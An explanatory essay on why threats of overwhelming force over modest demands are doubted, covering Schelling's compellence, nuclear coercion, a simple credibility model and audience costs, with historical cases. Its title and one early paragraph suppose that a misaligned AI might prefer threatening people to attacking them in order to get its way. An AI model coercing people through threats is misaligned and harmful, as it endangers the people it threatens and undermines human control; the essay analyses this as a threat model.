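# Why threats of overwhelming force over modest demands are doubted, and whether the same would hold for a misaligned AI

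## What a compellent threat is and what makes a target give in

Coercion is the use of threats to change what someone else does. Parents, litigants and blackmailers all use it, but political scientists have studied it mostly between states, where the usual threat is military force. A state with overwhelming force often fails to get its way even when it asks for little, as the capture of an American ship in 1968 shows.

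On 23 January 1968 North Korean warships opened fire on the USS Pueblo, an almost unarmed American intelligence ship off the port of Wonsan, then boarded it and took the crew prisoner. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons and North Korea had none. President Lyndon Johnson ordered 361 combat aircraft and 25 warships to the region, according to declassified papers collected in *USS Pueblo* (Prados and Cheevers, 2014). North Korea held the men for 335 days, and tortured and starved them. It released them after long negotiations and an American apology that Smithsonian Magazine's *Time US Nearly Nuked North Korea Over Highjacked Spy Ship* describes as false. It kept the ship and in 2013 turned it into a floating museum.

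Washington did not threaten a nuclear strike to get the crew back. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told his Pacific commander to avoid anything that looked like an ultimatum, and the nuclear plans that officers drew up that spring concerned a North Korean invasion of the South. According to Mobley's *Pueblo* (2001), Johnson told congressional leaders that he had seen twenty military plans, "but none of them would get our men back alive". *Standoffs*, a chapter in a 2017 book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, still lists the episode among failed American threats, because their data count military manoeuvres that accompany a demand as a threat. Whether or not the episode counts as a threat, North Korea held the 82 surviving sailors for eleven months despite America's enormous capacity to hurt it.

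### Coercion and brute force

The vocabulary for such threats comes largely from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he distinguished taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Taking it is brute force, which works on a flood as well as on an army. Making someone give it to you is coercion, which works only if the victim has something to lose, foresees the violence, and can avoid it by giving in. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, describes coercive conflict in Schelling's sense as violent communication about intentions and commitment.

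A state can fail at coercion and still get what it wanted by force, which makes the failure easy to mistake for success afterwards. In the autumn of 1939, Stalin demanded bases and territory from Finland to protect Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union attacked. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Finland ended up ceding more land than Stalin had first asked for, and perhaps 127,000 people died on the Soviet side. The Soviet threat had still failed as coercion, as did the American ultimatum to Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, which Saddam Hussein rejected before a coalition drove his army out of Kuwait.

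Carrying out a threat can harm the threatener as well as the target, so a coercer would prefer words to be enough (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017, *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*). A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. It might also prefer threatening people to attacking them, because a successful threat would spare it the harm and risks of a fight and leave intact the people and machines it still needed.

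A threatener has two ways to make refusal unattractive. It can threaten *denial*, which means the target will lose the disputed thing even if it resists. Or it can threaten *punishment*, which means hurting the target, without taking the disputed thing, until keeping it is no longer worth the harm. The coalition facing Iraq could threaten denial because it had the army to retake Kuwait. Nuclear weapons are useful mainly for punishment, because a government cannot use them to rescue hostages and cannot occupy a city it has destroyed.

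### Deterrence and compellence

*Compellence* uses a threat to make a target change what it is doing or give something up, such as territory it holds, while *deterrence* uses a threat to keep a target from doing something it has not yet done, such as invading. Schelling drew this distinction in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960; the noun "compellence" seems to date from *Arms and Influence*, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017).

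The same threat can be deterrent to one side and compellent to the other. For Washington, American threats against China in the 1950s were deterrent because they protected Taiwan, but for Beijing they were compellent because they forced China to accept the division of the country. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) avoids this problem by classifying threats according to the existing situation, regardless of who is in the right. A threat counts as compellent if one state explicitly demands that another materially change that situation and backs the demand with military force. The dataset therefore excludes China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross into North Korea, because American troops had not yet crossed, even though Washington had already approved the move.

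Writers disagree about whether a compellent threat needs a deadline. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, says it does, and Schelling thought so too. Without a deadline, the target can put off complying forever. But Sechser finds that compellent threats rarely include one, because leaders like to keep their options open.

Scholars widely believe that compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects four explanations:

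- Schelling's concerns who has to act first. A state that deters can draw a line and wait, and the other side has to start the trouble. A state that compels has to start it itself if the target simply sits still. The last chance to avoid a fight then lies with the threatener, and the target may reasonably expect it to take that chance.
- Barry Posen argues that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, whereas respecting a deterrent one does not.
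- Robert Art points to humiliation. Everyone can see a government hand something over. A government that never attacks can say it never meant to.
- Psychologists find that people mind losing what they have more than they value an equal gain, which would make a target cling to a possession harder than it would chase a new one.

These are reasons to expect a difference, but they do not by themselves measure one. They do show that a threat can fail either because the target doubts it or because the target believes it but thinks giving in would mean losing too much.

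### What the target has to believe

Whatever the demand, the target asks itself what will happen if it refuses and what will happen if it complies.

*Credibility* is how likely the target thinks the threatener is to carry out the threat if the target refuses. A threat that later turns out to have been a bluff may still have been credible when the target had to answer it. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment* that nobody supposed Churchill had to recalculate overnight whether Britain would really fight on its own beaches. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, however, was a matter of policy, and threats of that sort take work to make believable.

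*Assurance* is the promise, stated or implied, that a target that complies will be spared. It gets less attention than credibility, but coercion depends on it just as much. A target that expects to be punished anyway has no reason to comply.

### Two conditions for a threat to work

A few symbols make it possible to keep these things apart.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| V | what the demand is worth to the threatener |
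| D | what conceding costs the target |
| H | the harm that punishment does to the target |
| C | the execution cost: everything the threatener loses by carrying out the threat, including retaliation and the reactions of others |
| G | what punishing gains the threatener after a refusal |
| A | what backing down costs the threatener |
| p | the probability of punishment, in the target's eyes, if it refuses |
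| q | the probability of punishment, in the target's eyes, if it complies |

Take the target first. If it refuses, it expects to lose p × H. If it complies, it gives up D for certain and still runs whatever risk of punishment remains, so it expects to lose D + q × H. Complying is the cheaper course when D + q × H is smaller than p × H, that is, when

**(p − q) × H > D.**

The target gives in when the harm from the punishment, multiplied by how much complying reduces the chance of being punished, is greater than the loss from making the concession.

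Suppose the target would lose 5 by conceding and 100 if punished. Complying is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of punishment by more than five percentage points. If the target expects a 30 percent chance of punishment for refusing and none for complying, the threat works. If it would still face a 27 percent chance after complying, the same threat fails, because the target would give up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3. At the extreme, a threat can be entirely credible and still give the target no reason to comply, because punishment is almost certain either way. Sechser notes that some writers see the American ultimatum to Iraq in 2003 this way, on the view that the Bush administration meant to invade whatever the answer.

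Besides the market value of the thing demanded, D must include the humiliation that Art describes, the extra pain of a loss, and the further demands that Posen expects, to the extent that the target thinks giving in now will encourage them. A demand that looks trivial from outside may therefore not be trivial to the government that receives it.

Now suppose the target has refused. If the threatener punishes, it gets G and pays C. If it backs down, it loses A. Punishing is the better course when G − C is greater than −A, which is to say when

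**G + A > C.**

The threatener carries out the threat when its gain from punishing the target plus its loss from backing down would exceed its loss from following through.

V appears in neither condition. It determines whether the threatener wants to make the demand, and it enters G only if carrying out the threat also delivers the thing demanded. Driving Iraq out of Kuwait did that, but mining a North Korean harbour would not have freed the Pueblo's crew. When a threat is pure punishment, G consists mostly of the value of teaching the target a lesson. In a message that Mobley quotes, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the American commander in the Pacific, told Washington that he doubted any military move would help to free the men, though some "would teach North Korea a lesson".

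The target's estimate, p, links the two conditions. The target cannot see G, A and C directly, so it has to guess how likely it is that G + A exceeds C, and that guess is its p. If it knew all three, p would be 1 or 0. Schelling's point about the first move also bears on p, because a threatener that can still choose peace without losing much has a small A, and the target knows it. The threatener has to guess too, because it cannot see D. During the talks of 1939, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and asked repeatedly whether Finland might give up this island. The Finns realised what they were trying to learn and refused to play along.

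This account simplifies standard crisis-bargaining models, and no single model in the literature takes exactly this form. In Sechser's basic model, for example, the threatener chooses how much to demand, knowing that a larger demand brings a larger prize and a greater risk of refusal. If the target refuses, war follows, and each side has some chance of winning everything and suffers a fixed loss from fighting. The two conditions above instead hold the demand fixed and let the threatener back down. They also treat punishment as all or nothing and assume that both sides weigh a small chance of disaster by multiplying its probability by the harm it would do. Real governments haggle, escalate by degrees and may fear a catastrophe out of proportion to its probability.

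Even so, the conditions help make sense of the Pueblo case. H was potentially immense, and *Standoffs* judges that releasing the Americans would have had little material consequence for North Korea. If H was a thousand times D, a gap between p and q of just over one in a thousand should have been enough. But D may have been larger than it looked, because a quick release would have cut short any propaganda about the capture. Within days, the CIA consulted two former North Koreans, one of whom said the regime would exploit the capture for propaganda at home and abroad.

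There is also evidence that p was low. A CIA estimate of February 1968, published by Prados and Cheevers, judged that North Korea probably believed the United States was too busy in Vietnam to escalate. American officials had already given Johnson good reasons not to escalate. An intelligence memorandum of 28 January warned that military action would almost eliminate the chance of an early release of the crew and would probably draw China and the Soviet Union further in. So for getting the crew back, G was negative, and C included the risk of a wider war.

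## Why a threat that costs more than the demand is worth is doubted

### Massive retaliation and its critics

The idea that a threat can be too destructive to believe became a public controversy in 1954. On 12 January the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that the United States could not afford to prepare for every kind of war in every place. Security was costing more than $50 billion a year, and the government expected an $11 billion deficit for 1954. In the speech, *The Evolution of Foreign Policy* (1954), Dulles said the country would depend instead on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing". The policy became known as massive retaliation.

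Dulles compared massive retaliation to policing. A town does not post an armed guard in every home, because would-be thieves know that it can punish them. The comparison omits that a burglar believes the threat of prison partly because imprisoning him does the town very little harm and because he cannot burn the town down in return.

Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, and Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat whom Eisenhower had beaten in 1952, had both objected to massive retaliation by March, according to Teaching American History's *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a critique from that month. The critique asks what would happen if the other side could "retaliate against the retaliation", and warns that a government left with a choice between doing nothing and dropping an atomic bomb would be tempted to drop the bomb. Dulles gave some ground. According to TIME's *Emphasis on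 Capacity*, he told reporters that he had never said the United States would retaliate instantly, and that the essential thing was being able to. Nobody doubted that the United States had the capacity, only whether an American president would use it over a border war in Asia.

William Kaufmann, a young political scientist who later advised seven secretaries of defense, turned that doubt into a theory in an essay published the same year. *Realistically imagining the unimaginable* (Li, 2018) recounts his argument that a deterrent threat works only if the enemy believes that the United States is able to act, that it could inflict losses greater than the enemy's gains, and that it really would act. Atomic bombs met the first two conditions but not the third. Korea was evidence that Washington would not act, since the United States had just fought a long and costly war there without using them.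 An opponent planning another local attack had little reason to expect total war in reply. Kaufmann later wrote that "a hundred Koreas would still be cheaper" than a nuclear exchange with the Soviet Union. A president who made that comparison would choose another Korea, and Moscow could make the same comparison. Kaufmann therefore wanted stronger conventional forces, because an opponent could believe a threat to fight another limited war.

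*Force and diplomacy in nuclear age* (2022), a blog's repost of a Cold War essay, objects that massive retaliation "poses risks for us out of proportion to the objectives to be achieved". This is the *disproportion problem*: a threat is doubted when carrying it out would hurt the threatener far more than punishing the target could help. The problem also affects deterrence, since Dulles meant massive retaliation to deter attacks. But it seems to arise more often in compellence, where the threat is meant to make the target give something up, and Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann give the fullest explanation of why.

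### Why nuclear weapons suit most demands badly

According to Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), a compellent threat is more likely to work if the threatener can credibly threaten to seize the disputed item, and if carrying out the threat would do the threatener little harm. They argue that nuclear weapons do badly on both counts. Their 2017 book adds an argument about stakes, which Perkovich summarises in his review, *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (2017).

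Nuclear weapons are useful mainly for punishing a target, not for seizing what it holds, so the gain from punishing (G) usually doesn't include the value of the demand (V). Most nuclear-armed states also have conventional forces that could take the disputed thing directly. A target that has already decided to face those forces is unlikely to give in to a nuclear threat, which it finds harder to believe.

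That last step depends on how heavy the losses in a conventional victory would be. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, point out that a threatener who expects to win a conventional war only after terrible losses may prefer the bomb. Their example is the United States in 1945, when it faced the prospect of invading Japan. A conventional alternative undermines a nuclear threat when the threatener could win conventionally with few losses, as a great power facing a small one usually can.

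The execution cost, C, includes how other states and the threatener's own citizens would respond if it carried out the threat. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect a government that used nuclear weapons to win a concession to face condemnation from allies and neutral states as well as enemies, and possibly sanctions or military action. Other states might build nuclear weapons to protect themselves from the same treatment, and the government's own citizens might turn against it. A threatener would face most of these consequences even if its target had no nuclear weapons. If the target did have them, C would also include whatever the target destroyed in return.

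The argument about stakes, the most open to challenge of the three, is that the state making the threat usually has less at stake than the target. It wants to change a situation it has been living with. If it has managed for decades without an island, it can probably manage for another decade, which puts a rough limit on what the island is worth to it. The target also wants to avoid the pain of losing something it already has. Petrucelli's review of *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* gives the example of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. It seems unreasonable to expect China to start a nuclear war over them, so a Chinese nuclear threat to obtain them would not be convincing.

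Some compellent demands are meant to reverse a change that has only just happened. When the United States demanded in October 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, the missiles had only recently arrived. Downes and Glaser note that Sechser and Fuhrmann's own case studies include threateners with large interests, among them the United States in Cuba, and criticise the book for not examining how those interests affected credibility. The claim that compellers have little at stake is a generalisation about typical disputes and does not follow from the definition of compellence.

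Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) still conclude, in *Nuclear Coercion in Myth and Reality*, that threats of nuclear attack "for offensive political purposes fundamentally lack credibility". They allow exceptions, in a passage that Downes and Glaser quote. Nuclear weapons could give a state leverage if its conventional forces were too weak to get what it wanted, if the stakes were exceedingly high, or if the consequences of using nuclear weapons first became much less severe. Sechser and Fuhrmann think such conditions are "exceedingly rare". Downes and Glaser agree that they are rare, but think they have occurred and could occur again. So the two pairs of scholars disagree less about why such threats are doubted than about how often a state would gain more than it lost by carrying one out.

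### A worked example

In an invented example, a threatener demands a strip of coast that is worth 10 to it (V = 10) and that the target would lose 10 by giving up (D = 10). For simplicity, the target is sure that it will be safe if it complies (q = 0), and the threatener can back down without losing anything (A = 0). The threatener could threaten either a limited strike on a naval base or the destruction of a city.

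| | Limited strike | Destroying a city |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the target (H) | 40 | 10,000 |
| Execution cost (C) | 6 | 500 |
| Gain from punishing (G) | 8 | 10 |
| Result of punishing after a refusal (G − C) | +2 | −490 |
| Result of backing down (−A) | 0 | 0 |
| What the threatener does after a refusal | strikes | backs down |
| Chance of punishment in the target's eyes (p) | 1 | 0 |
| What the target does | concedes | refuses |

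The target reasons backwards from the end of the dispute. Suppose it has refused to hand over the coast, and the threatener must decide whether to destroy the city. Destroying the city will not undo the refusal. If the threatener goes ahead, it loses 500 and gets a lesson worth 10. If it backs down, it loses and gains nothing, so it will back down. Knowing this, the target expects to lose 10 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. A threatener that reasons the same way can foresee this and has no reason to expect the threat to succeed.

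The same reasoning implies that the target will give in to the threat of a limited strike. If the target refused, the threatener would come out 2 ahead by bombing the base, so the target expects the bombing. It would rather lose 10 by giving up the coast than 40 by being bombed. The threatener therefore gains 10 without bombing, compared with the 2 it would have gained by striking. Game theorists call this way of reasoning backward induction.

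The limited strike succeeds although it is 250 times less harmful than destroying the city. Moving from the base to the city raises the gain from punishing, G, only from 8 to 10, because a threatener can gain only so much by teaching a lesson over a strip of coast. The execution cost, meanwhile, jumps from 6 to 500. Even if destroying the city somehow delivered the coast as well, G would rise only to 20, still far short of 500.

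The threatener could make the threat credible by arranging to lose heavily if it backed down. With G at 10 and C at 500, A would have to exceed 490, so the threatener would have to lose more than 49 times the value of the coast by backing down. Few governments would risk that much over a strip of coast, and the target would have to believe that this one had.

### Is a one-in-a-thousand chance enough?

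One objection is that the target can give in without being nearly certain that it will lose a city. It gives in when (p − q) × H is greater than D, so with H at 10,000, D at 10 and q at 0, any p above one in a thousand is enough. The limited strike needs a p above one in four. The more destructive threat can therefore work even if it is far less credible, and threatening two cities would lower the required p further. Scholars who believe in nuclear leverage reason similarly. In the view that *Standoffs* describes and then tests, few issues short of a nation's own survival would be worth enduring a nuclear attack, so a nuclear-armed state should find it much easier to get its way.

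The reply fails in the worked example because the target can work out p from what it knows. If it knows G, A and C, and knows that the threatener will deliberately choose the better course, it puts p at exactly zero. The product of p and H is then zero, whether H is 10,000 or a million. Threatening a second city would raise H without making the attack more attractive to the threatener, and would probably raise C as well.

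Real targets never know this much. The other leader may enjoy revenge, have no idea what sanctions would do to his country, or be unable to bear looking weak. Call a threatener reckless if, by its own reckoning, G + A is greater than C even for a city. If the target thinks there is a probability r that the threatener is reckless, and is sure that any other kind would back down, then p equals r. At r = 1 in 500, the target's expected loss from refusing is 20, so it should hand over the coast. At r = 1 in 5,000, the expected loss is only 2, so it should keep the coast. The reply is therefore a strong one when the threatener might be reckless. A threatener can also raise p above zero by deliberately letting events slip partly out of its control, which is called brinkmanship.

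Whether the target should concede now depends on how common recklessness is and on who makes threats. Suppose only one of 10,000 governments is reckless. It always threatens, and 5 percent of the others, about 500, bluff. A target that receives a threat then has roughly a one in 501 chance of facing the reckless government, and should concede. But once targets concede, the other 9,500 or so governments can see that bluffing works, and they lose nothing by it because A is 0. If they all start to threaten, the chance that a threat is serious falls to one in 10,000. The target's average loss from refusing then falls from 20 to 1, so it stops conceding.

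If more than one government in a thousand were reckless, the target would have to concede even if every government made the threat. Nuclear powers could then expect to win small concessions whenever they demanded them. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that nuclear powers' compellent threats succeed no more often than other states' threats. This is some evidence against that prediction, though few of the nuclear powers' threats mentioned nuclear weapons.

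Another difficulty for a sane government trying to seem reckless is that it tends to keep acting sanely. In October 1969 Richard Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that a frightened Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to settle the war. Nuclear-armed B-52s flew in circles over the polar ice cap. But Nixon wanted to hide the alert from the American public, and according to Downes and Glaser he kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff. Moscow was also unsure what he wanted, so the episode is a poor test of whether a frightening enough display would have worked.

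The reply also assumes that governments multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms and act on the product. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed in 1979 that people tend either to ignore very unlikely events or to give them too much weight. Downes and Glaser suggest that states in a crisis often ignore them. A target may give nuclear escalation a probability of essentially zero, or may not consider it at all because it seems too implausible. A government that treats a one-in-a-thousand chance as zero will refuse just as it would if it knew the threat was a bluff.

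But Downes and Glaser think an unexpected nuclear threat can force the target to consider a possibility it had dismissed, and that this is one of two ways such threats can succeed. Kahneman and Tversky's observation suggests that the target might then overestimate the danger. A threatener therefore has some reason to hope that shock will make an inattentive target give in, even if calculating the risk would not.

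There is little direct evidence on how far states act on remote nuclear dangers. If they took these dangers very seriously, some might make large concessions to nuclear-armed rivals before receiving any demand. Downes and Glaser know of no example. But they also point out that a target usually does better by waiting, since the threat may never come and the target can still give in if it does. The lack of known examples is therefore consistent with either patience or scepticism about the danger.

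The target also can't estimate the risk precisely enough to know whether to concede. It should refuse if the chance of losing the city is one in 10,000, because the expected loss is 1, but concede if the chance is one in 100, because the expected loss is 100. No intelligence agency can reliably tell those two probabilities apart. When the probabilities are this small, an equally small suspicion that the threatener might attack even after a concession also removes the reason to concede.

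The small-probability argument is therefore strongest when the target knows little about the threatener and has some reason to think it reckless. Most nuclear powers in most disputes are familiar governments with long records of caution and an obvious interest in backing down, so the argument is weak when applied to their threats.

### The same weapon when survival is at stake

The example so far has paired a terrible weapon with a minor demand, so it can't show which of the two makes the threat doubtful. Changing only the demand can. Destroying a city still does 10,000 of harm, and the threatener still loses 500 by doing it. But the threatener is now a small nuclear-armed state whose army has collapsed, and it demands that an invading force stop its advance. It values its own survival at 1,000, and destroying one of the invader's cities would raise its chance of surviving by 60 percentage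 points, so G is 600 instead of 10.

Working backwards again, the invader imagines that it has ignored the demand. The threatener would then gain 600 and lose 500 by striking, so it would strike. The invader concludes that p is 1, and it would rather halt than lose 10,000, even if giving up the conquest meant losing several thousand. The threat is now believable, although nobody would believe a threat to use the same weapon and do the same harm over a strip of coast.

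The execution cost would probably fall too. A government that expects to be gone within a week has little reason to fear sanctions or diplomatic isolation, and an enemy about to destroy it can do less further harm in retaliation. If C fell to 50, the strike would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of survival by more than five percentage points. A state certain to perish whatever it did might strike merely to punish, because a G of 10 would exceed a C near zero.

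Downes and Glaser expect governments in this position to feel less bound by norms against using nuclear weapons, and perhaps to decide that the norms do not apply to them. They point out that governments that endorsed protecting civilians before a war have deliberately attacked civilians once they became desperate to win. There is little evidence about nuclear weapons themselves, because nuclear powers have almost never been in this position. Downes and Glaser's closest example is Israel during the 1973 Yom Kippur War.

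The disproportion problem can also arise without nuclear weapons. Suppose a state threatens to bomb its neighbour's ports in a quarrel over fishing rights. If it would lose 100 from reduced trade and retaliation and gain 10, the neighbour will doubt the threat for the same reason that the other target doubted it would lose its city. With conventional military action over the Pueblo, the United States would also have lost more than it gained. Nuclear weapons make the mismatch common because a state would lose so much by using them that very few goals can justify it.

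In the survival example, the threatener would strike after a refusal whether the invader's loss from halting, D, was 10 or 1,000. A catastrophic threat can therefore be believable even when the demand is modest for the target, if the threatener itself has enough to gain by carrying out the threat or enough to lose by backing down.

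## What voters, allies and other states make a threatener pay

When a target refuses, other people decide much of what the threatener loses, whether it backs down or carries out the threat. Voters may punish a president who threatens a neighbour and then does nothing, which adds to A, the loss from backing down. Voters, allies and neutral governments may also punish a president who carries out the threat, which adds to C, the loss from carrying it out. A threat becomes more believable as A rises and less believable as C rises. So the target learns little from knowing that a leader faces an angry public unless it also knows what would make the public angry.

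### Fearon's model of a public crisis

An *audience cost* is what a leader loses at home or abroad by making a threat and then backing down. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) builds its model of crises around this loss. Two leaders confront each other in public, and at every moment each chooses whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the confrontation lasts, the more a leader loses by backing down.

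Suppose a leader would lose 20 on balance by going to war, and his audience cost for backing down grows by 1 a day. For the first 20 days he would rather back down than fight, and after that he would rather fight. An opponent who understands this and can still back down at little audience cost should then give way. If both leaders come to prefer war to backing down before either concedes, they go to war, possibly over something neither would have fought for at the start.

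Backing down hurts a leader more the longer a crisis lasts, so a leader who would never fight has a reason to drop out early, and one who stays in is more likely to mean the threat. Fearon concluded from this that once a crisis has begun, visible military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides took them into account before entering. The side whose domestic audience would punish retreat more harshly is less likely to back down, and he suggested that this would usually be the democracy.

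*Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (Slantchev 2012) lists the assumptions of the audience-cost model. Backing down must harm a leader beyond the loss of the disputed issue, this harm must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to grow so large that war becomes better for the leader than conceding. The leader must also have no other way to coerce the opponent, and threatening must not make conceding more damaging for the opponent.

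That last assumption often fails, because a public ultimatum makes giving in more humiliating and so raises D. But for a threat of catastrophe, the assumption that is hard to satisfy is that audience costs can grow large enough. In the earlier example, the threatener would lose 490 on balance by destroying a city over a strip of coast. If his audience costs grew by one unit a day, he would need 490 days of public confrontation before he preferred destroying it to backing down. Slantchev doubts that leaders can make audience costs large enough to commit themselves even to ordinary wars.

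### How large the cost of backing down would have to be

Suppose the threatener raises A above 490 by staking his office, his party and his alliances on keeping his word, so that he would lose 600 by backing down. He would then destroy the city if the target refused, and a target that understood his position would hand over the coast.

He should still hesitate to make the threat. If the target concedes, he gains 10. If it refuses, the better of his two remaining choices loses him 490. Writing s for the chance that the target concedes, the threat pays only if

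**10 × s > 490 × (1 − s),**

which means s must be above 98 percent. A 3 percent chance that the target misreads the situation, or has a government too proud to give in, is enough to make the threat a bad idea. The threat of a limited strike has no such threshold, because the threatener gains even if he has to carry it out.

A smaller audience cost might still help by discouraging bluffs. In the earlier case with one reckless government in 10,000, targets stopped believing threats because bluffers lost nothing by backing down. Suppose instead that a bluffer gains 10 if the target concedes and loses 90 if it has to back down. Bluffing is then worthwhile only if targets concede more than 90 percent of the time. In equilibrium, about a tenth of ordinary governments bluff, so about one threat in a thousand is serious. At that rate, targets are indifferent between conceding and refusing, and they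 concede nine times in ten.

So a leader who would never destroy the city could win the coast with an audience cost far below 490. But this works only if targets act on a one-in-a-thousand risk and know how much backing down would hurt the leader, and many real governments may do neither.

### Whether voters punish empty threats

Audience costs are hard to study through history because the more a leader expects to be punished for a bluff, the less likely he is to bluff, so the largest costs may never appear in the record. Survey experiments avoid this problem by assigning the leader's behaviour at random, according to Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), although the post also questions what such experiments show.

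*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) reports the best-known experiments of this kind, which were run within American opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The difference in approval between such groups measures the audience cost. In a made-up example, if 40 percent disapproved of staying out and 55 percent disapproved of the empty threat, the audience cost would be 15 percentage points.

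Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions and throughout the population, with politically active citizens especially likely to impose them. His preliminary evidence suggested that people cared about the reputation of the country or its leader. The finding also seems to hold outside the United States. *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* reports similar results from repeating four experiments, including one on audience costs, in countries such as India, Israel, Japan and Nigeria.

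It is less clear that a leader can control the penalty for backing down. Tomz reported that it rose with the level of escalation. But Trager and Vavreck point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that it rose when a country backed down after fighting had begun. Tomz found no evidence that displays of force beforehand made any difference. A leader who hopes to get his way without fighting needs the penalty to rise before the fighting starts.

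The experiments may also overstate A. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, describes an objection by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, who argue that the usual comparison measures both people's dislike of a president's inconsistency and their dislike of his having threatened force at all. Only the first gives him a reason to follow through. Carrying out the threat won't win back people who disliked it, and if the threat was to destroy a city, carrying it out would presumably make them angrier.

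How people react to a broken commitment also depends on their views of the policy. In a trade experiment in *Promises or policies* (2014), only respondents with no opinion on trade policy reacted when they learned that their leader had broken an earlier commitment. If foreign threats work the same way, A should be smallest for the most destructive threats. Nearly everyone would have an opinion about destroying a city over a strip of coast, and those who thought it monstrous would be relieved to see the president break his word.

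### What leaders did in real crises

In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Iran hostage crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, and found hardly any. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished its leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. Where audience costs did appear, the public was already hawkish and had often pushed the leader into making the threat, so it is hard to tell whether people were angry about the broken promise or the weak policy.

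They also found that leaders avoid binding themselves. An earlier study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences". Dulles's promise to retaliate by means and at places of America's choosing was similarly vague. Such wording lets a leader who wants to retreat say that the opponent's action was not the kind he had warned against, or that some minor gesture, such as boycotting the opponent's Olympics, has already carried out the threat. To raise A above 490, a threatener would have to give up all these ways out in advance, and the historical record suggests that leaders very much want to keep them.

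The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion by studying great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. In Slantchev's summary, Trachtenberg claims that democratic leaders avoid binding themselves with public threats, and that when they do bind themselves, their opponents take no notice. Slantchev thinks these two claims are hard to reconcile, because leaders would have reason to avoid public threats only if the threats bound them, in which case their opponents should notice.

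Both claims can be true if foreigners misjudge a penalty that weighs heavily on the leader. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments do misjudge democracies this way. This is dangerous because A rises without raising p, so the leader finds it harder to retreat while the target sees no more reason to give in.

Slantchev also uses Trachtenberg's own cases against him. In 1911, during a dispute with France over Morocco, the German foreign secretary Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling, and the government suffered heavy political damage when it settled for less. That is good evidence that audience costs exist, but Germany settled anyway, so they were too small to make war the better choice.

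The evidence that democracies make more believable threats is weaker than the evidence that leaders are punished for bluffing. Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, re-examined the datasets that scholars had used to support the claim about democracies and found few successful democratic threats in them. Slantchev replies that this claim was never part of the audience-cost model, only a guess about which governments have larger audience costs. The guess may hold for some democracies. Potter and Baum studied 35 years of disputes and found that voters need both widespread media and a robust opposition to learn of a leader's foreign policy blunders. Where either is missing, a leader can back down with little fear of punishment.

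### What others charge for carrying out the threat

There is less evidence on C, because no government has destroyed a city to win a small concession. Sechser and Fuhrmann expect other states to react severely. How severely depends partly on whether those states would be protecting themselves or making a sacrifice to punish someone else.

Allies can do serious harm by withholding help. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. The United States, their most important ally, refused to support the pound until they agreed to withdraw, and Britain gave way within weeks. Nobody had used or seriously planned to use a nuclear weapon. Allies have also reacted to talk of using one. When President Truman told reporters in November 1950 that using the atomic bomb in Korea was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington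 within days.

Allied governments might object less if their own citizens approved. *Atomic responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Joshua Schwartz found the American public surprisingly supportive of nuclear strikes by allies and partners. A threatener that depends on foreign bases or loans has more to fear than one that doesn't, but its allies might not abandon it.

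Sanctions are less certain still, because they also hurt the countries that impose them. If a government promises to stop buying a nuclear attacker's oil, the attacker may doubt the promise for the same reason that a target doubts a disproportionate threat. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions on both. It lifted most of them in 2001, once it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. An attack on a city would cause far greater outrage than those tests did, but the episode shows how quickly a government can drop a punishment when it needs something from the offender.

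*Balancing* means arming or forming alliances against a dangerous state. Governments have reason to do this even if they don't care about justice. If a state destroys a city over a strip of coast, its neighbours will want protection, and they may seek it before the attack. Slantchev points out that a threat alone can draw in outsiders or prompt military countermeasures that leave the threatener worse off. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, applied to join within three months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

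Some neighbours might build nuclear weapons instead. Downes and Glaser note that a new nuclear state could deter an opponent from using nuclear weapons and then feel freer to use its own conventional forces. The threatener would win one strip of coast but lose its advantage in later disputes. But a nuclear programme takes years, so a leader who expects to leave office soon might not care.

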